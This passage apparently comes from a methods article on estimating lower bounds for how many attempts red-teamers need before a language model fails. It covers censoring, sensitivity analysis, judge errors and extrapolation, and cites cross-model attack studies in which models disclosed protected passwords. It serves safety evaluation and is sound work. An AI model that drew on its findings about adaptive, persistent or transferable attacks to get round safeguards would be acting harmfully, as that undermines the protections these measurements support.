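| Model fails by attempt 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacker continues, model fails by attempt 20 | 18 | 18 |
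| Attacker continues, model still unbroken at attempt 20 | 72 | 72 |
| Attacker stops at 10, model would have failed by attempt 20 | 18 | 72 |
| Attacker stops at 10, model would still have been unbroken at attempt 20 | 72 | 18 |

In world A, stopping is unrelated to failure, and the model would fail by attempt 20 in 56 of the 200 runs, or 28%. In world B, attackers tend to quit just before they would have succeeded, and the model would fail by attempt 20 in 55% of runs. For the last two rows, the log contains only their total, which is 90 in both worlds.

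Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that a world like A exists for every possible log. In that world, failure and stopping are independent. At each attempt, the probability of failure is the share of ongoing runs in the log in which the model fails, and the probability of stopping is the share of the remaining runs that the attacker then abandons. This world produces the same log, apart from chance. A statistical model that assumes independence can therefore always fit the data, and Tsiatis warns that a good fit does not confirm the assumption. In the paper's example with two causes of death, 61% of animals would reach age 5 if only the first cause existed. When the causes are dependent, the standard calculation gives 47% or 17%, depending on the strength of the dependence.

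World A is only one candidate, since infinitely many combinations of dependence and failure times fit the same data (*HACSurv*, 2024). Features can narrow the choice if the evaluator assumes how they affect the times. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which proportional hazards and accelerated failure time models with features escape Tsiatis's non-identifiability result. The answer then depends on the assumed model, though, and Li and colleagues found clear departures from proportional hazards in their conversations with language models. It is safer to look for information outside the logged times.

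### What the transcripts can reveal

Before a model fails completely, it may answer part of a harmful request. A judge can score this partial compliance after every attempt, and the evaluator can check whether the scores predict which runs stop early. The evaluator should compare runs that have the same features and have reached the same attempt.

Suppose 120 runs are unbroken after attempt 10. In 60 of them the model has partially complied at least once, and in the other 60 it has only given flat refusals. Attackers then abandon 15 runs in the first group and 33 in the second. Among the runs that continue, the model fails by attempt 20 in 18 of 45 in the first group and 3 of 27 in the second. Partial compliance predicts both stopping and failure, so it is no longer credible that the two are independent given X, unless some unrecorded cause happens to cancel the effect. The sequential weights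 described earlier can correct for this.

Even if the scores don't predict stopping, the attackers may have decided when to stop based on something that isn't in the transcript, such as a new idea or a tip from a colleague. The judge may also have scored the wrong thing. This check can therefore refute independence given X, but it can't confirm independence given the history. Wang and colleagues' method assumes independence given the history, and they advise users to run diagnostics and suggest a sensitivity analysis.

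### Deadlines and planned stops

If the log gives a reason for each stop, the evaluator can compare attackers who quit at attempt 20 with attackers who ran out of time there. Lower partial-compliance scores among the quitters would suggest that they gave up on runs that were going badly. Similar scores would be reassuring, but they wouldn't prove that the two groups were equally likely to succeed if they had continued.

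The deadline group is a good standard of comparison only if people who joined late faced the same risk of failure as those who joined early. The evaluator can test this on the first few attempts, which the log contains for both early and late joiners. *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves* (Slud and Rubinstein, 1983) studies the equivalent problem in clinical trials, where high-risk patients may enrol late. In its examples, only strong trends combined with heavy censoring caused noticeable bias in the Kaplan–Meier curve.

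A similar test works when attackers announce their stopping points in advance, as in the example of weak and strong targets. In the dangerous version, attackers tend to give up on weak targets, and the fixed-cutoff method gives a bound of 36 attempts instead of 20. Every attacker makes at least ten attempts unless the model fails first, so the evaluator can compare the first ten attempts in runs with a planned stop at 10 and in the other runs. The model fails within those attempts in 8.5% of the first group and 3.1% of the second. Detecting this gap with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 300 runs per group.

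This test requires no extra runs, but the log must contain the planned stopping point even for runs that ended in failure. It also covers only the first ten attempts, so it would not detect a difference between the two kinds of run that begins at attempt 15.

### Changing the cap or the pay at random

Assigning caps at random can test whether the cap itself alters the attack. If half the runs are capped at 20 attempts and half at 60, the failure rates over the first 20 attempts should be similar. A difference beyond chance means the attackers are pacing themselves, or those with one cap quit more selectively than those with the other. Similar rates don't rule out selective quitting that occurs to the same degree under both caps.

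Randomizing attackers' pay tests more directly whether quitting is selective. In the weak-and-strong-target example, suppose the evaluator offers a random half of the attackers a bonus for completing 100 attempts. The bonus raises the share of runs that persist from 30% to 80% for the weak target and from 90% to 95% for the strong one. The bound estimated from the persistent runs then drops from 36 to 22, close to the correct value of 20. The drop shows that quitting was selective and that the original bound was too high.

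However, the bonus can fail to expose the problem. If it raised persistence from 30% to 33% on weak targets and from 90% to 99% on strong ones, a quarter of the persistent runs would still face weak targets, so both halves of the experiment would give 36. The bonus may also make people try harder, which shortens the time to failure. Offering it for attempts rather than successes, and only after attempt 10, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

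### Following up a random sample of stopped runs

All these checks look for signs of how abandoned runs would have gone. The most direct check is to continue some of them. Medical researchers do the equivalent when they trace patients who have disappeared from a study, which they call *double sampling*. *Addressing an Idiosyncrasy in Estimating Survival Curves Using Double Sampling* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2001) develops a version for estimating survival curves when people may drop out selectively. Their *Software for Estimating Survival Curve with Double-Sampling Data* (2001) comes with a note that the design requires "no assumptions about how different dropouts and nondropouts are in their survival".

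Following up dropouts can greatly change an estimate. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) studied 8,977 patients in an HIV programme in Kenya, 3,624 of whom had dropped out. Staff tried to trace 1,143 of the dropouts and located 621. Based on the records alone, estimated mortality one year after enrolment was 1.7%. Adding the deaths that staff discovered raised this to 2.8%, but that estimate still treated the 621 as representing only themselves. Using them to represent all the dropouts raised it to between 9% and 10%.

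In the weak-and-strong-target example, the model would fail by attempt 35 in 26.4% of the runs with a planned stop at 10, compared with 10.0% of the rest. An evaluator who follows both groups to attempt 35 needs about 83 runs per group to detect the difference with 80% probability. In about 76 of the 83 runs with an early stop, the model has not failed by the end of attempt 10. Continuing those runs to attempt 35 takes at most 1,900 more attempts.

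Besides exposing the problem, the sample helps repair it. Since 40% of attackers plan to stop early, the overall rate of failure before attempt 36 is

0.4 × 26.4% + 0.6 × 10.0% = 16.5%.

With 83 followed-up runs and 600 persistent ones, the standard error of this estimate is about 2 percentage points. The evaluator can repeat the calculation with successively lower candidate bounds until the estimated rate is 10% or less. In a large enough sample, the resulting bound is 20 again.

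*Double sampling for informatively missing data in electronic health record-based comparative effectiveness research* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) sets out two conditions for this kind of repair. Given the recorded information, who is selected for follow-up and whether it succeeds must be unrelated to the missing outcome, and every kind of dropout must have some chance of being followed up. The first condition replaces the assumption about why people dropped out. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for longitudinal two-stage designs with outcome subsampling* (Landsiedel, Petersen and van der Laan, 2026) makes the same point about measured histories, which must explain everything about dropout that matters for survival unless there is a follow-up sample.

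Using the history can still improve precision. In simulations by Landsiedel and colleagues, an estimator that used it often had 30–50% less variance than a weighted Kaplan–Meier curve, and up to 73% less. But some standard confidence intervals for the new estimators covered the truth only 76% of the time, until the researchers estimated the variance on data held out from model fitting.

The evaluator should plan how to sample abandoned runs for reopening before any runs begin, for instance by drawing a random number whenever an attacker quits. *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis*, a study of HIV patients in Malawi, notes that a planned sample requires fewer assumptions than using tracing data that staff collected for other reasons. Reopening only the abandoned runs that look interesting would bring back the original problem of non-random selection.

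The same problem can return if some attackers decline to resume. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* describes an HIV study that tried to trace all 68 of its lost patients. Recorded deaths rose from 29 to 69 out of 410, but 22 patients remained lost, and their immune systems had been much weaker before treatment than those of the patients still in care. Suppose attackers resume 46 of the 76 unbroken runs in the red-team sample and decline to resume the other 30, and 9 of the resumed runs end in failure before attempt 36. Together with the 7 runs that had already ended in failure, that makes 16 known failures among 83 runs. The failure rate could then be anywhere from 19% to 55%, depending on how many of the other 30 would have failed. Even the lowest figure is nearly twice the rate among persistent runs, but the range is too wide for an accurate correction.

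### Is a resumed run the same run?

Time to failure is defined by what would have happened "had the run gone on". With an automated attacker, the evaluator can restore the conversation and the program's memory and continue the run, much as Maor Lotan and colleagues propose for agent tasks that employees abandon. The main danger is that conditions have changed since the run stopped. For example, the provider may have updated the model or its filters, or begun watching the attacker's account more closely.

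A human attacker who comes back after a week has rested, may have read about a new technique, and is probably being paid to return. It may even be unclear how the original run would have continued, because an attacker who has run out of ideas has no next attempt. Slud and Rubinstein mention similar doubts among statisticians about how to interpret a failure time that would have come after censoring.

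The evaluator therefore has to decide what "going on" means before collecting the data. It could reasonably mean that the same attacker continues within a day, with the same tools and for a fixed fee per attempt, or that a specified program takes over. These definitions give different values of T, so the evaluator should state which one the final bound uses.

The evaluator can also measure the effect of the interruption by pausing a random sample of runs that nobody wanted to abandon, resuming them after the same delay and comparing them with uninterrupted runs. If the paused runs end in failure sooner, rest or new ideas are probably helping the attackers, and the follow-up sample will exaggerate how dangerous the abandoned runs were. Finding no effect is weaker evidence, because a break may affect people who had given up differently from people who were happy to continue.

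### How much dependence would change the bound?

An evaluator who cannot follow up any runs can still ask how selective the stopping would have to be to undermine the bound. For runs with features x and time to failure t, the weight that would fully correct the retained runs is

w(x, t) = P(C ≥ c0 | X = x) / P(C ≥ c0 | X = x, T = t).

Under conditional independence it equals 1 everywhere. Otherwise it is unknown, but the evaluator may be willing to assume that it never exceeds some number Λ. In other words, whatever its time to failure, a run's chance of continuing to the cutoff is at least 1/Λ of the average for runs with the same features. Among runs of one kind, this gives

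P(T < L) = E[w · 1{T < L} | C ≥ c0] ≤ Λ × P(T < L | C ≥ c0).

The true error rate is therefore at most Λ times the rate among retained runs. If we calibrate several kinds of run together, the same bound holds after the usual inverse-censoring weights restore the mix of features.

With Λ = 2, a 90% bound has to hold for 95% of the retained runs. In the dangerous version of the example, this lowers the bound from 36 to 17, which covers 91.8% of all runs. In the other version, where discouraged attackers give up on strong targets, the bound drops from 14 to 7. That is below the naive bound of 10, which holds without any assumption about stopping, so the evaluator should report 10. The adjustment helps only when the unadjusted bound is too high.

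Instead of choosing one value of Λ, the evaluator can calculate how large Λ would have to be to undermine each possible claim. For the dangerous version:

| Claimed 90% bound | Retained runs that fail earlier | Largest Λ at which the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 8.5% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| 17 | 4.9% | 2.0 |
| 11 | 3.1% | 3.2 |

The largest true weight in this example is 1.69, so the claim of 20 attempts is safe but the claim of 30 is not. A real evaluator wouldn't know this weight, but could get a rough idea of plausible values by leaving out a recorded feature, such as the attacker's experience, and seeing how much the weights change. If they change by a factor of 1.5, an unrecorded trait could plausibly have a similar effect. But the evaluator can't use the log to rule out a trait with a larger effect.

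This approach comes from research on causal effects. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, wanted to predict how a patient would respond to a treatment when doctors might have chosen who received it for unrecorded reasons. Their assumption is about odds. Given the features, learning the hidden trait can change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. If "treatment" means continuing to the cutoff and a share r of runs does so, the largest possible weight is

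Λ = r + Γ(1 − r).

If 60% of runs continued (r = 0.6), Λ = 2 corresponds to Γ = 3.5. If 90% continued, the same Γ would give Λ = 1.25, because fewer runs would be missing.

Jin and colleagues describe two calibration procedures. The first takes a lower and an upper limit on each weight and assumes the worst case, in which every run that fails before its bound has the upper limit as its weight and every other run has the lower limit. In the example, no weight can be below 0.6, because the chance of continuing cannot exceed 1. With limits of 0.6 and 2, at most 31 of 1,000 retained runs may fail before the bound, compared with 99 in ordinary split conformal calibration. In a very large log, this gives a bound of 11. The second procedure also uses the fact that the true weights average 1, which leads to the rule above and a bound of 17. Its guarantee holds for the evaluator's own log with a chosen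 probability, so a log of limited size requires a further margin.

Jin and colleagues tested the first procedure on simulated data with hidden traits that they made nearly as harmful as Γ allowed. Across 1,000 repetitions of each setting, with Γ up to 5, coverage stayed above the target, but it fell below the target when calibration ignored the hidden traits. They also prove that the procedure degrades gradually if the assumed limits are wrong. With limits of 0.6 and 2, if one retained run in 20 had a true weight of 3, coverage would drop by at most about 8 percentage points.

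A limit on each weight can be stricter than necessary. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) instead limits the average size of the change, so a few runs can have large weights. This suits a log in which a small group of attackers behaves very differently from the others, but a limit on the average is harder to translate into a statement about when people quit.

### When the log lacks some stopping points

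The Λ calculation needs the stopping point of every run, including those that ended in failure. For logs that lack this information, Slud and Rubinstein offer a different measure, ρ, which at each attempt is the hazard in runs that have already stopped divided by the hazard in runs that are still going. When ρ = 1, their estimator is the Kaplan–Meier curve. If ρ is above 1, the attackers have been abandoning runs that were more likely to end in failure, and the Kaplan–Meier curve is too optimistic.

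For the dangerous version of the example, different values of ρ give these results:

| Assumed ρ | 90% bound | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stopped runs would never have failed) | 40 | 81.9% |
| 1 (Kaplan–Meier) | 28 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 23 | 89.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 90.4% |
| Infinite (stopped runs would have failed at the next attempt) | 11 | 94.7% |

The true ratio is about 3, and assuming this value gives the correct bound. The two extremes, 40 and 11, come from Peterson's 1976 limits, which hold for any dependence between stopping and failure. The lower extreme is one attempt above the naive bound because a run still unbroken after attempt 10 can fail at attempt 11 at the earliest. Bedford and Meilijson note in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* that Peterson's limits are the tightest possible at any single time but not for the survival curve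 as a whole.

Peterson's limits are often too far apart to be useful. Slud and Rubinstein applied them to 167 men from a prostate cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating heart attacks as the event and deaths from stroke or a blocked lung artery as censoring. At 51 months, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival was 31%, while Peterson's limits were 17% and 43%. Assuming that ρ was between ½ and 2 narrowed the limits to 26% and 36%. To choose a range for ρ, they suggest comparing the best recorded predictors of survival between people who left a study and those who remained.

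Copulas describe the dependence in another way. A *copula* is a function K that combines two separate survival curves into a joint one:

P(T > t, C > c) = K(P(T > t), P(C > c)).

If the evaluator picks K, the log determines the curve for T. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) traces this method to Zheng and Klein (1995) and describes two common families, Clayton and Frank. Each family has a parameter that sets the strength of dependence, often expressed as Kendall's τ. This is 0 under independence and 1 if longer times to failure always go with later stopping points.

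K and τ are difficult to choose. *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (2026) notes that earlier approaches work when the dependence is sufficiently restricted or specified from outside. Other papers try to estimate the dependence from the data. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) gives the example of a drug trial that patients leave as their health worsens, where Kaplan–Meier overstates survival. *HACSurv* also estimates a copula, but acknowledges that the data cannot uniquely identify the true one. Any such estimate depends partly on the chosen family of copulas, so an evaluator should not treat it as a measurement of how selectively attackers quit.

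It is more defensible to vary the strength of dependence between stopping and failure and report how the bound changes. *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) does this after adjusting for recorded factors that influence both. In red-teaming, the evaluator would first put the features and partial-compliance scores into the weights, then use Λ, ρ or τ only for the remaining dependence.

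### A tolerance for lost coverage

Stopping by choice is unlikely to be perfectly exogenous, so the useful question is how much coverage the evaluator can afford to lose. Let r be the share of runs that continue to the cutoff, m the rate of failure before the bound L in those runs, and d the corresponding rate in the others. Then

P(T < L) − m = (1 − r)(d − m).

Stopping is *exogenous enough* for the bound L at tolerance ε if this difference is at most ε. When runs have different features, the condition applies to the difference after weighting.

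In the dangerous version of the example, the difference of 6.6 percentage points at L = 36 exceeds a tolerance of 2 points. At L = 11 the difference is 2.1 points, so the same behaviour by attackers can be nearly acceptable for a short bound and unacceptable for a long one. If attackers give up mainly on strong targets, the difference is negative, and stopping is exogenous enough at any tolerance even though it clearly depends on T. The definition covers only whether the bound is safe, and a safe bound may still be much lower than it could be.

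If runs stop early only at random caps that attackers cannot see, d − m is zero by design. If attackers choose when to stop, a follow-up sample can put an upper limit on d − m. Suppose the model fails before the bound in 8 of 83 runs in each group. The estimated difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends to about 9 points. With 40% of runs stopping early, the loss of coverage could be as high as 3.6 points. A tolerance of 2 points requires d − m to be at most 5 points, so finding no significant difference is not enough. If the true failure rate is 10% in both groups, the evaluator needs about 445 runs per group for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that d − m is within this limit.

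Without follow-up, the evaluator can assume a value for Λ, which limits the loss to at most (Λ − 1)m. For a 90% bound and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, Λ can be no higher than 1.2. The evaluator should set the tolerance before seeing the results and state whether the claim that the loss is within it rests on a design, a follow-up sample or an assumption. The tolerance does not include errors from small samples and estimated weights.

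A log needs the following information to support such a claim:

| What to record | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| Every planned run, including any that never started | To avoid selecting runs by their outcome |
| Assigned caps, announced stopping points and pay rules, including for runs that ended in failure | To compare groups over the attempts they have in common and test the effects of caps and pay |
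| Time of every attempt, starting date and deadline | To tell who was still active when the deadline arrived |
| Reason for stopping, from a fixed list, at the moment of stopping | To separate discouragement, boredom, bans and outages |
| Full transcript with the judge's scores, including attempts that the attacker did not submit | To check whether the course of a run predicts stopping |
| Attacker's identity code, experience and tools | To adjust for skill and find repeated runs by one person |
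| Model version, filter settings and a saved copy of the conversation | To resume the run under the same conditions |
| Probability of selection for follow-up, who resumed the run, after what delay, and any refusals | To weight the follow-up sample and limit the effect of missing answers |

The reason for stopping is the easiest of these to collect, but also the hardest to recover later. Someone who quit in week one and answers a survey in week four may already know that another attacker broke the model, and may remember their decision to quit differently.

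## What the bound says about the next attacker

Even if stopping is exogenous and the weights are exact, the guarantee covers only a run that is exchangeable with the logged ones. The next attacker and goal must come from the same pool as the logged runs, and the model version and safeguards must be unchanged.

### A more skilled mix of attackers

Suppose half of the logged runs come from skilled attackers, against whom the model fails with probability 1% at each attempt, and half from novices, against whom it fails with probability 0.1%. These are the rates from the weak-and-strong-target example, so the 90% bound is again 20 attempts. If skilled attackers later make up 90% of the runs, the coverage of that bound drops to

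0.9 × 0.99^19 + 0.1 × 0.999^19 = 84.2%.

The correct bound for the new mix is 12. An evaluator who recorded skill and knows the new mix can find it by reweighting the runs. Each skilled run gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each novice run 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, multiplied by any inverse-censoring weight. Reweighting makes the bound somewhat less precise, since 1,000 logged runs become equivalent to about 610 equally weighted ones.

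Reweighting works if the model lasts as long against each group of attackers as it did before and the log contains enough runs from each group. It can't correct for kinds of attackers missing from the log. If a share s of future runs comes from such attackers and the rest resemble the log, a 90% bound is guaranteed to cover at least (1 − s) × 90% of runs, which is 81% when s = 10%.

The choice of attacker can matter a lot even when every attacker is a program. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three AI models attack one another in 945 battles over 21 tasks. The attacker had up to 15 rounds to make the defender break a rule of its task, and it could see the earlier responses. The defender started each round afresh. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 16.8% of its battles as attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%.

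Results also depended on the attacker's goal. In a follow-up with 60 battles per defender and task, Opus disclosed a protected password in 30 battles and Gemini in 3. On a task about accepting a research paper, attacks succeeded 26 times against Gemini and never against Opus. A bound calibrated on one of these tasks would be badly wrong for the other.

Changing the safeguards can move the true bound in either direction. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. In the version with extra training, one attack method's success rate within ten queries was lower (75%, down from 98%), but another's was higher (67%, up from 36%). A new model version therefore needs new runs, because reweighting the old ones cannot reveal a change in the time to failure for attackers of the same kind.

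### Prompts picked for their high bounds

An evaluator may want to relax the checks on prompts with high bounds. Average coverage doesn't justify this. Suppose the model fails with probability 1% at each attempt on every prompt, but a poor prediction method gives nine prompts in ten a bound of 5 and the rest a bound of 104. The bound of 5 covers 96.1% of runs and the bound of 104 covers 35.5%. The average is

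0.9 × 96.1% + 0.1 × 35.5% = 90.0%,

so the bounds are valid, yet the model fails too early on almost two thirds of the prompts that look safest.

A high bound may reflect a resistant prompt or an overoptimistic prediction, so picking the highest bounds selects for overoptimistic predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that when people select cases by their predicted values, coverage for those cases may be far below the nominal rate. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* lists this problem as a limitation for prompts with especially low or high bounds.

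The evaluator can fix this by applying the same selection to the calibration set. If they relax checks whenever the uncalibrated prediction exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, they can calibrate on only the prompts whose predictions exceed that threshold. In the example, a large enough calibration set would then give those prompts a bound of 11. With 1,000 calibration prompts, though, only about 100 would be left.

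Picking the ten best prompts from a batch is harder to correct for, because whether one prompt makes the list depends on the others. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops a calibration method for such rules, with coverage that holds conditional on a prompt being selected. Sesia and Svetnik instead offer a way to screen many cases at once. A red team could use it to flag prompts on which the model is likely to last 50 attempts, while approximately limiting the expected share of flagged prompts on which the model fails sooner.

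The same selection effect arises when a company tests ten versions of a model and publishes the highest of the ten bounds.

### The first failure among a thousand runs

A 90% bound allows one run in ten to fail early. Over 1,000 independent runs, the expected number of early failures is 100, and the probability that there are none is

0.9^1000 ≈ 2 × 10^−46.

Suppose the model fails with probability 0.5% at each attempt. The 90% bound for one run is 22 attempts. But if 1,000 people attack the model independently, the probability that at least one succeeds on their first attempt is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%.

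For a 90% chance that all 1,000 runs reach the bound, each run must reach it with probability 0.9^(1/1000), or about 99.99%, which means only about one run in 9,500 can fail before the bound.

The ranking argument shows how large a log this would require. If n logged runs and m future ones are exchangeable, the shortest of them all is in the log with probability at least n/(n + m), counting a tie between a logged and a future run as in the log. When it is, the smallest logged time is a lower bound for all m future runs. For 1,000 future runs and 90% confidence, n must be at least 9,000. A log of 1,000 runs gives only 50%. The bound holds without independence and, like the naive bound, still holds if some logged runs stopped early.

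Real attackers are unlikely to be independent, since they copy each other. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful input sequences against the models that had originally failed, and the sequences worked again in 67% of trials. They worked in 12% of trials against the other two models. If all runs failed or survived together, a 90% bound would hold for the whole thousand with probability 90%, so dependence can make it more likely that the bound holds for every run. But once a successful attack circulates, the next attackers no longer resemble those in the log, and the bound may fail for most of them.

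Another approach estimates how failure probabilities vary across queries. Let F(τ) be the share of queries on which the model fails with probability at most τ. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the chance that at least one of n future queries has a failure probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. If one query in 1,000 is above τ, the chance of at least one such query among 1,000 is 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates such risks from small evaluation sets to large deployments. Its forecasts also depend on past queries being representative of future ones.

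### When the judge is wrong

Missed failures are the dangerous error because they lengthen the logged times and can make the bound too high, whereas false alarms shorten the times and so lower the bound. If the judge never missed a failure, the first flag would come no later than the first real failure, so a valid lower bound on the time to the first flag would also be valid for the time to failure.

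Let p be the chance of a real failure at each attempt, s the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of harmless responses that it flags. If its errors are independent, the chance of a flag at each attempt is

h = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

With p = 1%, a very large log would give these results:

| Judge | Chance of a flag per attempt | Reported 90% bound | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
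| No errors | 1% | 11 | 90.4% |
| Misses half of failures, no false alarms | 0.5% | 22 | 81.0% |
| Misses 74% of failures, no false alarms | 0.26% | 41 | 66.9% |
| Misses half of failures, flags 1% of harmless responses | 1.49% | 8 | 93.2% |
| Misses nothing, flags 23% of harmless responses | 23.8% | 1 | 100% |

When failures are rare, a small false-alarm rate can outweigh many misses. If the judge misses half of the failures, the two errors cancel at a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. This holds only if the errors are random. A judge that never recognises one kind of harm will miss it on every attempt, so the logged times for goals involving that harm will be far too long.

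The rates of 74% and 23% come from two judges in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which compared automated judges with three experts on 100 prompts and responses. The experts agreed with one another 95% of the time, and the best judge, GPT-4, agreed with them 88% of the time. After the comparison, a judge with few false positives was chosen, which makes sense for showing that an attack works. For a lower bound, it is more important that the judge miss few successful attacks.

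An evaluator can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether the bound is too high or too low. Topol's judge agreed with human labels in 76.5% of cases and disagreed in 17.1%, but those disagreements could have been mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance, based on 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, several judges did little better than chance. One judge correctly labelled 45% of one model's responses to direct requests and 58% of another's. However, people labelled only responses that a separate judge had flagged, which left out most obvious refusals. The results are a good reason to have a person confirm each flag, but they don't show that judges mislabel half the responses in an ordinary log.

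Confirming flags takes fairly little work, and a program can resume the run after a false alarm. To find missed failures, people have to read a random sample of unflagged responses. If one in 200 is a missed failure, a sample of 300 will contain only one or two on average. Finding none in 300 would still be consistent with a rate of about 1%, which is as high as the failure rate in the example.

Both kinds of error could affect the battles run by Jain and colleagues. The live check stopped 13 of them on outputs that did not meet the final definition of success. A broader search for protected information raised the number of successes from 108 to 152, although some of the extra cases only repeated text the attacker had supplied. For Opus as defender, the count rose from 25 to 48 out of 315. A 90% bound allows about 31 early failures in a log of that size, so the choice of definition could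 determine whether Opus gets a bound of 15 rounds.

### How much effort the log allowed

The same battles look very different with a smaller budget. Jain and colleagues rescored them as if each had ended sooner:

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 failed | GPT-5.4 failed | Gemini 2.5 Pro failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

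An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave the range after 15 rounds as 8.3–19.0%. The difference matches the 13 battles that the live check stopped.

If future battles come from the same mix of tasks and attackers, the 90% naive bound is 15 rounds for Opus, somewhere from 11 to 15 for GPT-5.4, and somewhere from 6 to 10 for Gemini. With a limit of five rounds, the bound would have been 5 for all three models. The 15-round cap limits the bound for Opus, and the success rate was still rising at that round.

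The number of rounds is only part of an attacker's effort. In a smaller test with the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the responses succeeded in 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without this history succeeded in none. A bound calculated from attackers without this history would therefore be a poor guide to attackers who can learn from it.

Some recent metrics put a price on effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* gives a successful attack a score of

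1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of extra calls to the target model and N is the maximum. Against the open model Zephyr 7B, an attack with a budget of 20 steps and a one-step attack had almost the same success rate, at 60.0% and 60.8%. After the discount, the 20-step attack scored 48.0% and the one-step attack still scored 60.8%. But the 20-step attack's score fell by exactly a fifth, the largest possible discount, on all three models in the study. The metric must have charged every success for the full budget, so these scores can't separate early successes from late ones. A log of times to failure would.

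Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in computation instead, plotting each attack's success rate against the average number of arithmetic operations used so far. Against Qwen2.5 7B, one attack needed about 39 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate and another needed about 400 trillion, although both had a limit of ten queries. A bound of ten attempts can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation. An evaluator can measure T in operations or dollars instead of attempts without changing the conformal argument. However, the operation counts include running the target model, so they don't measure what someone attacking a hosted service would pay.

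### Extrapolating past the longest run

The conformal bounds described so far cannot exceed the length of the longest run. SABER (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*) gets past this limit by assuming a model of how attacks succeed. In this model, each harmful request has a fixed chance θ of success per attempt, and attempts are independent. Across requests, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b.

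The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^N. Under the Beta assumption, this is

S(N) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The approximation holds when N is large. Dividing S(N) by S(n), the share unbroken after a smaller number of attempts n, removes the constant:

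S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^a.

If 25% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and a = 0.37, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.1^0.37, or 10.7%, unbroken after 1,000, so the predicted attack success rate is 89.3%. Feng and colleagues estimate a from the number of successes in n attempts at each request. This requires testing to continue after the first success, but most red-team runs stop there.

SABER was tested on 159 HarmBench requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, 10,000 attempts per request were used to establish the true success rates. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate. The simpler method assigns a success rate of zero to any request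 for which all 100 attempts failed.

SABER's errors were small, but in nine of the 12 combinations it erred in the dangerous direction by underestimating the attack success rate. In the worst case it predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues' confidence intervals account for uncertainty about *a* but not for the possibility that the distribution has the wrong shape.

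In every combination, the attacks eventually broke at least 72% of the requests. By contrast, an evaluator who needs a 90% bound beyond the longest run has seen fewer than 10% of runs end in failure. Suppose 5% of requests have failed after 100 attempts. If all requests are equally hard, the 10% point comes at about attempt 205. If difficulty varies a lot (a = 0.05), under the Beta model it comes at about attempt 400. With so few failures, the evaluator may not be able to tell from the log which value is closer. A conformal method would report 100, which is less informative but doesn't depend on an assumption about how difficulty varies.

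Attackers who learn pose a more basic problem. When attempts are independent and each request has a fixed θ, the hazard can never rise, because the easiest requests fail first. In the battles run by Jain and colleagues, the attackers succeeded 3 times in round 1 and 32 times in rounds 2 and 3. Under independence, the first-round rate implies a success rate of at most 4.7% by round 15, but the actual rate was 11.4%. This gap is a reason not to use the formula for adaptive attackers. It is not a failed test of SABER, which Feng and colleagues designed for repeated independent sampling.

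An evaluator can check an extrapolated forecast by fitting the assumed distribution to the first 50 attempts and comparing its prediction with the results at attempt 100. A good match supports the distribution up to attempt 100, but the attack may behave differently at attempt 1,000. The evaluator should therefore report the conformal bound and the forecast separately, and state the assumed distribution next to the forecast.
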